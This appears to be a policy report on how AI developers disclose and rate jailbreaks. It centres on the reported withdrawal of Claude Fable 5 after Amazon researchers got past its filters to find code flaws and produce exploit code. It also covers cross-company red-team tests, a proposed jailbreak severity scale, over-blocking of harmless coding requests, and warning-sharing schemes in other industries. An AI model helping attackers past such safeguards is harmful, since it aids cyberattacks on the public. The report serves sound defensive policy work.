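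Much of the harm from a jailbreak falls on the public, whereas copying directly threatens the companies' own revenue. A cheap model trained on Claude's answers can take customers from OpenAI and Google as well as from Anthropic, so each company has a commercial reason to help the others catch whoever is copying. If several companies have comparable models, access to any one of them may be enough to make a good copy, which makes distillation another weakest-link problem.

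Anthropic says that other companies' observations, shared through this cooperation, helped it attribute some of the February campaigns. The Forum has disclosed less than this about any shared jailbreak. Yet in August, Just Security wrote that US companies were not working together to stop distillation. Both accounts can be true if the companies exchange technical data but avoid planning a joint response.

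It is unclear whether pooling has reduced copying. OpenAI accused Moonshot of copying almost six months after the reports of pooling, although some of the copying may have happened earlier. More useful measures would be how many fraudulent accounts each company closed because of another's warning, and how quickly the same customers returned through a reseller.

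## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 after another company found a jailbreak

Amazon and Anthropic belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose agreement lets members tell each other about jailbreaks privately. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past some of the safeguards on Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. Amazon told Anthropic, but Amazon's chief executive also told the US government, and by the end of the next day nobody could use the model.

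### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Claude Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US and British governments and several private organisations had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak.

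Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also develops its own models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found the bypass within days of the launch and that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. This account comes from people familiar with Amazon. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), it is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies, which it does not name, also called senior officials on the evening of 11 June or the next morning.

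On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including those Anthropic employed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the legal basis novel. For years, the department had told companies that remote access to software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

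| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June, 1 p.m. in Washington | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives Lutnick's letter |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| 14 June | Senior technical staff from Anthropic are in Washington for talks |
| 16 June | The talks have ended with the controls still in place |
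| 26 June | Lutnick lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

### Whether Anthropic refused to act

Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports the government's version, which David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, gave on 13 June. Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. The administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly". An official told Axios that the government had spent hours on Friday trying to persuade the company. Another source complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said that the government would never have imposed the controls if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

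Anthropic's side says the 90-minute demand came without earlier warning or details of the threat. In its statement that evening, Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the jailbreak was narrow. It argued that recalling models over findings like this "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

The claim that Anthropic declined to withdraw the model is well supported. Anthropic says it thought a recall was unjustified, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a separate report that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. The claim that Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak is weaker, because a company could hardly train and test a new filter in 90 minutes. But Anthropic did know what Amazon had found, and had apparently already sent Amazon's report to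 an outside expert.

The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason for acting. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had lost trust in Anthropic after it expanded the list of organisations with access to Mythos. The list included a South Korean telecoms company that they suspected of links to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers export controls, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). If Kessler is right, a better way of reporting jailbreaks might not have prevented the shutdown.

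### How dangerous the finding was

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. They got the model to identify some of the flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's statement of 12 June described only the discovery of minor, known flaws. The company disclosed the exploit code on 30 June.

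Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

Katie Moussouris, a security expert who helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, the company she founded, she argues that the researchers had made ordinary defensive requests and then needed several manual steps to turn the answers into test scripts. She thought the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed and that "any attempt would only weaken the model for defense". Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that about 100 security professionals, some from Google and Nvidia,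 had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report, and Anthropic had chosen her. But she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, and her reading of the report fits Anthropic's tests of other models. Her reading and those tests together are good evidence that attackers could have obtained everything Amazon's test produced from other sources.

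Less capable models could find all the flaws in Amazon's test, so the test could not show whether the same technique would have let someone use Fable 5 to find much harder ones. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of the level Mythos had set. On this view, the same bypass matters more on Fable 5 because the model behind the filters is stronger. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but that claim covers only the reported results.

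The list of uses that Anthropic published after the model's return also does not fully support its description of the finding as routine defensive work. Anthropic classes repairing simple or already identified flaws as benign, and finding flaws that other tools can find as low-risk. But it classes exploit development as high-risk, and Fable 5's filters should block uses in that group. By these standards, most of what Amazon found was minor, but the exploit code was harder to dismiss.

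### A new filter and its cost

Anthropic trained a new safety filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined the safeguards before and after the change. The government had treated the earlier version as inadequate on 12 June, but according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

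The filter recognises a particular kind of request and leaves the model's abilities unchanged. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that a filter tuned to one known technique does nothing about undiscovered ones.

The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, as Moussouris had feared. Anthropic did not say how many. If it wrongly blocked one extra request in 200, a programmer who sent 100 requests a day would lose one about every two days. Users had already complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad.

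The repair probably gave the public little protection against the flaws in Amazon's report, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could identify the same flaws, and an attacker could also have used GPT-5.5. The filter is easier to justify as a precaution against use of the technique on harder targets, where Fable 5's greater ability would matter.

Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), he kept the option of reimposing them.

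### What nobody had agreed beforehand

Amazon had several ways to report its finding but no agreed procedure. It could tell Anthropic directly, and the Forum's agreement also allowed it to warn OpenAI and Google. Neither Anthropic's statements nor the press reports mention such a warning. The government learned of the jailbreak through calls from company executives, who did not have to get the finding checked first. Kessler said that the government makes its own assessments and pointed to CAISI, but did not describe any test done before the letter. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision; the rules did not require them to.

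There was no agreed deadline either. When Anthropic finds a flaw in another company's software, it aims to wait 30 days before publishing the details if the flaw is serious, and 45 days otherwise, unless a fix comes out sooner. Anthropic says it got 90 minutes in this case. The two situations differ because a provider can switch off a hosted model at once, while a software company cannot switch off every copy of its program. A very short deadline would be reasonable if attackers were already using a jailbreak to cause serious harm. Officials reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had used this one, but they have published no evidence, and Anthropic says they never raised the suspicion with it.

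The two sides also had no common way to describe the danger. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow, while Sacks argued that any bypass letting people operate a cyberweapon was serious. Both could be right, since a jailbreak can work on few tasks and still be dangerous. Anthropic has since started work on a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Jassy had told Bessent that the cyber abilities of all the leading models were a concern, but the controls covered only Anthropic's two models. OpenAI later limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, but GPT-5.5 never came under the controls. Anthropic had found that GPT-5.5 could do everything described in Amazon's report, so an attacker who wanted that kind of help could switch models, while security teams that relied on Fable 5 lost it without warning.

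This outcome could make companies less willing to share jailbreaks. A developer may hesitate to tell officials about a weakness if those officials might shut its model down the same day, and Nolan quotes a policy researcher who warned of this. A company could also report a competitor's jailbreak to try to get the competitor's model withdrawn. There is no evidence that Amazon had this motive, and as a large investor it stood to lose from the shutdown. But the officials who received the calls had no independent rating to help them tell a serious warning from a self-interested one.

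Anthropic has promised to notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to let it test the new safeguards. The commitments Anthropic published on 30 June do not include a similar promise to warn other providers.

### Who learns about a jailbreak, and when

Disclosure works differently in Anthropic's programmes for outside researchers, the clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, and the tests that Anthropic and OpenAI ran on each other's models in 2025.

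| Arrangement | Who learns of the weakness | When | Warning to other affected providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's finding | Anthropic and US officials | Within three days of the launch | None reported |
| Anthropic's biology bug bounty | Anthropic | When a researcher submits it | The researcher needs Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Anthropic, then the public if the researcher publishes | Publication after agreeing the timing with Anthropic | The researcher may give one |
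| Proposed clearing house | All affected developers and relevant governments | At the same time, with publication later | Automatic |
| 2025 mutual tests | The two companies, then the public | Both reports came out on 27 August 2025 | Only through the published reports |

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers researchers up to $35,000 for reporting a new universal jailbreak that draws detailed information about biological threats from its models. Researchers must apply, and the non-disclosure agreement covers even jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed. Amazon's finding would not have qualified because it was narrow and concerned cybersecurity.

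Anthropic opened its cyber programme only after the shutdown. The programme pays nothing but requires no non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that Anthropic made the cyber programme more open than its biology programme because of outside pressure rather than any difference in risk. They also say that researchers outside the bounty programmes have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving biological weapons. That seems too strong in Anthropic's case. Its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form that anyone can use to report a universal biology jailbreak, although submitting it does not guarantee a reply or a warning to anyone else.

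### How a clearing house would have handled the finding

Barton-Cooper and Gleave base their clearing house on the CERT Coordination Center, which has passed reports of software flaws to the affected companies since 1988. The clearing house would grade each jailbreak on a common scale, with help from outside specialists, and warn the affected developers and relevant governments at the same time. After the waiting period, it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty from a fund the developers support, and release figures on how long each model's fixes took.

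In June, Amazon could have sent its report to such a body, whose staff could have tried the technique on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 as well as Fable 5. OpenAI and Moonshot, which makes Kimi, would have received the same warning and deadline as Anthropic. Officials would have had an independent grade and a list of the affected models before deciding what to do. The comparison with other models would have come from the body's staff instead of Anthropic, the company with the most to gain from a reassuring answer.

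But the waiting period would restrict the researcher, not the government. Officials would hear about the jailbreak before anyone had fixed it, and could still order a shutdown the same day. A low grade would make a shutdown harder to defend but would not prevent one. The clearing house also could not force a developer to act. Some developers might reasonably leave the behaviour alone if, like Moussouris, they thought blocking it would harm defenders more than attackers.

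Part of a system for reporting AI flaws already exists. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports into the CERT Coordination Center's existing process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the project is at an early stage and needs AI companies to take part.

### The tests that Anthropic and OpenAI ran on each other

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models by agreement, and they published their reports at the same time, according to heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?*. Each company ran its internal tests on the other's already released models. Both relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models to keep them from interfering with the tests.

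OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on jailbreaks, invented facts, deceptive behaviour and conflicting instructions. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but in one scenario they matched o3 after OpenAI corrected for its automated grader's mistakes. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found o3 better aligned with safety goals than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable to misuse.

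Agreeing on tests in advance removes much of the suspicion that surrounded Amazon's report. Both companies knew the tests were coming, and each had a reason to be fair because it could expect the other to examine its models just as closely. They could also correct errors before publication without a regulator waiting for an answer.

It is less clear that the tests made either company's models safer. Anthropic had identified cooperation with misuse as a weakness, and OpenAI said that GPT-5, which it released in early August, cooperated less. But OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings largely matched priorities it already had, so it might have made the same improvements without the tests.

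Tests of this kind could also have missed the Fable 5 jailbreak. They focused on the models' trained refusals, with some outer safeguards relaxed, whereas Amazon had got past Fable 5's filters. Tests designed to catch such problems would need to keep the filters on and take place before release. A company would then have to let a competitor test its unreleased model, a much larger concession than allowing tests on a model already available to the public.

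## A common scale for how serious a jailbreak is

After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with its partners in Project Glasswing. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

Providers need a way to rank jailbreaks because there will always be more of them. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an analysis in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites a June 2026 proof by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt.

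### The four axes

Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets from the jailbreak. Ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how quickly it could become a real-world problem.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools do the same job | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up |
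| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different ones |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

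Capability gain depends on the quality of the model's output. Suppose a jailbroken model lists 200 supposed flaws in a program and only three are real. An attacker needs expertise to pick out those three, so the jailbreak scores lower than one that returns only the three real flaws.

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. For example, a jailbreak would score high for capability gain but low for ease of weaponization if an experienced prompter needed two days to get it working and it then produced an attack that would have taken a security expert a month.

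The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) cites "Do Anything Now", a jailbreak from ChatGPT's early days, as an example of great breadth. It worked with almost any request.

### From four scores to one level

The evaluator adds the four scores, and the total determines the level: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If each were four times as serious, for example, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a CJS-1 jailbreak.

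It may seem odd to add the scores, since the danger of a jailbreak is closer to a product. A technique that helps twice as much on twice as many targets is about four times as dangerous. But Anthropic describes the scale as "logarithmic in spirit", and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. If G, B, W and D stand for the four factors behind the scores, then

log (G × B × W × D) = log G + log B + log W + log D.

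The sum can be too high when a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new. G is then zero, so the product is zero however broad, easy and well known the technique is, but the other three axes can still add up to a high score. Anthropic therefore has a separate rule that if capability gain scores zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. A zero on any other axis does not stop the scoring.

Addition also lets a high score on one axis make up for a low score on another. Suppose all four axes run from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that helps attackers only slightly but is broad, easy to use and public might score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. One that gives expert-level help with many tasks but is hard to use and secret might score 4 + 4 + 1 + 0 = 9. This ranking is reasonable for a company deciding what to repair today, since attackers can already use the first jailbreak, but it could mislead a government that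 wants to know how much harm the second would do if it leaked.

The calculated level is a minimum. An evaluator may raise it but may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- The jailbreak has produced something severe in itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no way to fix the problem soon.
- The jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with other unfixed ones.

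This rule stops a developer from calculating an embarrassing level and then arguing for a lower one. However, the four scores involve judgement, and a developer can avoid calculating a total by giving its own model's failure a zero for capability gain. The draft does not require anyone independent to check the scores.

### The same behaviour in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a real flaw in a free logging component that a huge number of Java programs use. The flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's servers, and it became public in December 2021.

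Anthropic describes two hypothetical jailbreaks that get a model to find the Log4Shell flaw, but their ratings differ "because the baseline moved". The first takes place in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could have found the flaw. That jailbreak gives attackers a lot, so it gets a serious rating. The second involves a present-day model. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

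The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for software flaws, treats time differently. Log4Shell received the maximum base score of 10 in 2021 and still has it, because an unpatched server is as easy to take over now as it was then. Unlike CVSS, CJS rates what the jailbreak adds rather than the flaw itself, so a rating of CJS-0 does not mean that the flaw is harmless.

By the same reasoning, the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's withdrawal would probably have rated at or near zero, since every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic therefore drafted a scale that supports its own side of the argument. The scale can reflect the officials' concern about harder targets only if evaluators try a technique on hard problems before rating it zero.

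### Repairs, deadlines and warnings

Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers currently dispute how severe an outsider's finding is, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act. A common scale would not force them to act, and Anthropic's draft attaches no deadlines or duties to its levels, but companies could agree on these in advance. The deadlines and warnings below are invented examples of how that might work.

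| Level | Repair | Whom to warn |
|---|---|---|
| CJS-0 | None required | Nobody |
| CJS-1 | In the next routine update | Nobody |
| CJS-2 | Within 30 days | Providers whose models have the same weakness |
| CJS-3 | Within seven days | Those providers and government testers |
| CJS-4 | At once, with access restricted until a fix is ready | Those providers and government testers, on the same day |

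A safety team with a dozen open reports could use the levels to decide which to work on first. The team could send warnings through the Frontier Model Forum's existing channel for sharing jailbreaks. In June, an agreed table like this would have let Anthropic and the government discuss the jailbreak's severity, not only whether to shut the model down within 90 minutes.

A company that receives a warning would still have to rate the jailbreak on its own model. A technique that works on the first try against one model may need many retries against another, or may unlock much less.

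The discoverability axis makes deadlines harder to set. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps secret scores zero on this axis, but the score jumps to the maximum if the researcher publishes it or someone leaks it. A company that gave itself 30 days because of the lower score might find attackers using the jailbreak on the second day. The axis also gives companies a reason to make researchers sign non-disclosure agreements, because secrecy lowers the rating. Companies could avoid both problems by basing deadlines on the level a jailbreak would have if it were public.

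### The Forum's proposal

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. The headline of Ferreira's report in Tom's Hardware describes it as similar to CVSS and as grading capability gains, scope, and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. These closely match Anthropic's first three axes. The headline does not mention discoverability, but headlines are short, so this is only weak evidence that the Forum dropped it. If it did, the Forum's ratings would not depend on whether a researcher stays silent.

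The clearest change is who backs the proposal. Anthropic published the first draft as one company working with partners, while the Forum speaks for an industry group that also includes OpenAI and Meta. A shared scale is more useful if competitors accept it, because a company is unlikely to use a rival's private scale to rate how serious its own failures are.

Resilient Cyber argues that people will doubt any scale that belongs to the companies whose models it rates. The Forum's proposal does not remove this doubt, because executives of the member companies make up the Forum's board. Resilient Cyber favours an existing standards group, and considers OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, the most natural home. OWASP has been developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which covers more than jailbreaks. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and so has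 a stake in the choice. The argument for independence is still good, particularly for capability gain, the score that a developer has most reason to set low.

### How a rival's weak model lowers the rating

Anthropic measures capability gain against what attackers can already use. In its first description of the scale, it included "other, weaker AI models" in that baseline. One company's safeguards can therefore affect another company's ratings.

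Suppose in January, a jailbreak gets company A's model to plan intrusions that no public tool could plan. The jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain, the maximum. In March, company B releases an equally capable model with almost no safeguards. Attackers can now get the same help from company B's model, so the capability gain of company A's jailbreak falls to zero and its level to CJS-0. Company A's model has not changed, but the company has lost much of its reason to fix it. Company B may get no rating, because nobody needs a jailbreak to misuse a model that does not refuse.

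The baseline also affects what a provider blocks. Anthropic classes a search for vulnerabilities as low-risk only if other tools or models can already find them, so some requests move from high-risk to low-risk when competitors' models improve.

Anthropic defends this approach by arguing that blocking what anyone can get elsewhere mainly hurts defenders. If several public models can find a flaw, attackers can use any of them, and a filter on Fable 5 does little except stop its customers from finding and fixing the flaw. This resembles the marginal-risk argument for publishing model weights. Anthropic adds that security specialists have long thought that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers.

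The burden on defenders can be large. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55 per cent fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic says the model's safeguards are as strong as its predecessor's. If that is right, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

One objection is that each weakly protected release can loosen the standard for every other company. Evaluators would have to decide whether to count a rival model's normal behaviour or its behaviour after a cheap jailbreak, and Anthropic's draft does not settle this. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* put the price of jailbreaking Grok 4.5 at $58. If evaluators count anything an attacker can get for $58, the least protected capable model sets the baseline for the whole industry. But counting only what Grok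 4.5 does with its safeguards working ignores a cheap route that attackers have.

The rule can even become circular. Suppose we could measure the help an attacker gets on a simple scale, where public tools provide 2 units and the jailbroken models of companies A and B each provide 6. If capability gain is the difference between a jailbroken model and the best alternative, then

gain at company A = 6 − 6 = 0, and gain at company B = 6 − 6 = 0.

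Each company can truthfully say that its model's failure gives attackers no extra help, because the other company's model has the same failure. But if both companies fixed their models, the help available to attackers would fall from 6 units to 2. Fixing only one model would not reduce it, so rating each company separately does not capture the benefit of fixing both.

0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, handles shared weaknesses in the opposite way. Under its *Jailbreak Evaluation*, each technique gets a score from 0 to 10 that depends partly on how many models and vendors it affects. A jailbreak that beats five companies' models would score higher with 0DIN than one that beats a single model, but could score lower on the CJS scale. 0DIN's approach is better for deciding whom to warn, while Anthropic's is better for deciding whether a filter at one company would stop anyone.

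Anthropic's defence is strongest when the alternative is a public scanner or an open-weight model, because nobody can withdraw those, but the provider of a hosted model can still add a filter. Evaluators could therefore give each jailbreak two levels, one that counts every available alternative and one that leaves out hosted models whose providers could still fix them. The Log4Shell example would be zero on both. Company A's jailbreak would be zero on the first but keep its January level on the second, which would show both companies and their regulators what a joint repair could achieve.

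AI companies faced the problem of choosing a baseline before anyone drafted a jailbreak scale. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice an open question and suggested that companies might benefit from a common approach. The choice also affects companies' safety frameworks. According to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every Forum member has a framework with capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one needs extra safeguards if it could enable serious harm without them.

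### What CVSS got wrong

CVSS has given software companies, security teams and regulators a common way to rate the severity of software flaws for nearly two decades. The number of flaws they have to sort is now growing quickly. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counted about 1,300 flaws of high or critical severity that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Claude Mythos Preview. Security teams need ratings to handle that volume, but they learn little from a label that 1,300 flaws share.

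CVSS is also poor at predicting which flaws attackers will use. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that fixing flaws in order of CVSS severity was no better than picking them at random. A severe flaw may sit in a program that few people run or that attackers cannot reach, while attackers exploit a moderate one every day. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has stopped using CVSS to set repair deadlines for federal agencies and now uses a decision method that gives more weight to circumstances, including whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

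Another system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, its third version could give an organisation the same protection as a CVSS-based strategy with an eighth of the repair work.

The CJS scale avoids part of this problem because it accounts for what attackers can get elsewhere and how easily they can learn the technique. But it does not account for whether anyone is using the jailbreak or where the model is running. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot may produce only embarrassing text, while the same technique could do great damage through a model that controls a company's servers. Resilient Cyber expects that organisations will have to make this adjustment themselves, and predicts from the experience with CVSS that most will not.

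Analysts also often give the same software flaw different CVSS scores. Disagreement could be worse on the CJS scale, because scoring capability gain requires knowing what every other public tool and model can do that month. The zero rule makes small disagreements matter more. Suppose two evaluators use the illustrative scale of 0 to 4 and agree that a jailbreak scores 3 on each of the last three axes. One gives it 0 for capability gain and stops at CJS-0, while the other gives it 1 and reaches a total of 10 out of 16. Because of that one-point difference, one company might do nothing and the other might start an urgent repair. Before anyone attaches deadlines to the levels, several teams should rate the same set of jailbreaks separately and compare the results.

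Predicting which jailbreaks attackers will use would require data on actual attempts. EPSS combines data from several security companies that monitor attacks across the internet. The equivalent data for jailbreaks is mostly in each provider's own logs, so an industry-wide forecast would require providers to share data on attempted misuse as well as the jailbreaks themselves.

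## How other industries share warnings about content and customers

AI providers that want to warn each other about misuse can look at industries where companies have tried this for years. Social media platforms share fingerprints of terrorist videos through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), and details of accounts involved in child abuse through the Lantern programme. DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences, but a customer can split an order among several suppliers, much as a user can divide a project between AI providers.

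### A database of terrorist content

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017, when Islamic State was using social media to spread propaganda. A member that finds a terrorist video computes a fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and adds it to a shared database if the video meets GIFCT's criteria. The video and the uploader's details stay with that company. If someone later uploads the same video to another member's platform, that member finds the matching hash and can send the video to a human reviewer. A match does not automatically lead to removal, because each company applies its own rules.

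According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), the database held about 2.4 million hashes of about 408,000 distinct items at the end of 2025. These items were roughly 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts. GIFCT had 39 members by then, including Anthropic, which joined during the year. GIFCT does not list Anthropic among the companies that use the database. Most of those companies run services where people publish their own content.

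The database's accuracy is hard to judge. Members can record whether they agree with a hash's label, but only about 2 per cent of hashes have any feedback. Nearly all of it is positive, but members choose which hashes to comment on, so the sample is not random. About three quarters of the labels that describe behaviour concern the glorification of terrorism, where a reviewer may have to tell propaganda from news reporting. Hashes are also difficult to check later because nobody can turn one back into the original picture. GIFCT (2025) notes that members sometimes delete a hash because they no longer hold the file it came from.

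Membership is voluntary, and X (formerly Twitter) left in 2025 to concentrate on its own safety work. Someone can still try to post a video on X that the other members recognise, and X now has to detect it without their help.

### Why fingerprints suit images better than prompts

An ordinary hash no longer matches a video after someone compresses it or adds a border, just as it no longer matches a reworded prompt. GIFCT therefore also uses perceptual hashes. Its *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* explains that visually similar content produces perceptual hashes that are "mathematically close", though these hashes take more computing to produce and compare.

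A simple perceptual hash shrinks a picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares. It records a 1 for each square that is brighter than the average and a 0 for the rest, giving 64 digits. A compressed copy might differ from the original in two or three digits, while an unrelated picture would differ in about 32. The platform picks a cut-off, say eight digits, and treats anything closer as a match. A higher cut-off catches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures, the same trade-off that providers face with safety filters.

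This works because people who spread a propaganda video want others to see that particular video. They can alter it only so far before it stops serving its purpose, so every useful copy resembles the original. But someone who sends a prompt to a language model wants the answer and doesn't care how the question reads. They can word the same request in endless ways, and two versions may share almost no words.

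Software can also compare texts by meaning, by converting each one into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. But defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing, so a match loose enough to catch rewordings would also catch many legitimate users. Fingerprints of prompts are still useful against people who paste in a jailbreak they found online, as many casual users and few determined ones probably do.

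### Lantern's warnings about accounts

The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against child sexual exploitation online, launched Lantern in 2023. Members share information about people as well as files, which brings the programme closer to what AI providers would need. Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* lists 31 participating companies, including three financial institutions, and these signals for the year:

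| Signal | Number shared in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Web addresses | 574,702 |
| Hashes | 369,230 |
| Keywords and prompts for generative AI | 32,729 |
| Pieces of account information | 6,941 |

Before a company shares a signal through Lantern, it must check by hand that the signal relates to a violation of its own child-safety rules. Each recipient must then investigate its own platform before acting, and Lantern does not ban anyone automatically. In one case, Meta shared signals after the police asked it about a suspected abuser. Block, a payments company, used them to find 18 Cash App accounts linked to suspected sales of abuse images. Block could hardly have recognised the payments from its own data, because money transfers look much the same whatever they pay for.

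Companies reported acting against about 31,500 accounts in 2025 because of Lantern, on top of the accounts that the senders had already dealt with. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* gave 102,082 for the previous year, so the number fell by more than two thirds even though companies shared many more signals. The Tech Coalition warns against comparing the years too closely, since companies report results voluntarily and are still changing how they count them. But it also acknowledges that companies are sharing less account information, that some signals are out of date when they arrive, and that offenders have learned to avoid detection, which suggests that the number of signals shared is a poor measure of success.

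In 2025, 15 of the 31 companies in Lantern contributed signals, up from eight the year before. This is more sharing than the economic models of information sharing predict, but the other 16 companies received warnings without sending any. Most companies used Lantern through its website, and only five had connected their own systems to it.

Lantern has begun to cover AI. Signals about AI-generated or AI-altered abuse material rose from 327 in 2024 to 5,641 in 2025. All of them were links that social media companies had shared, mostly to services that create fake nude images. The Tech Coalition planned to bring in more companies that offer AI and to start a group where they could work out which signals to exchange.

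### DNA orders split among suppliers

When a laboratory orders synthetic DNA online, the supplier compares the order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how industry started this screening after researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002. Screening remained voluntary in the United States for a long time.

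On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy that requires anyone with federal life-sciences funding to buy DNA only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and a researcher who breaks it can lose federal funding for up to five years.

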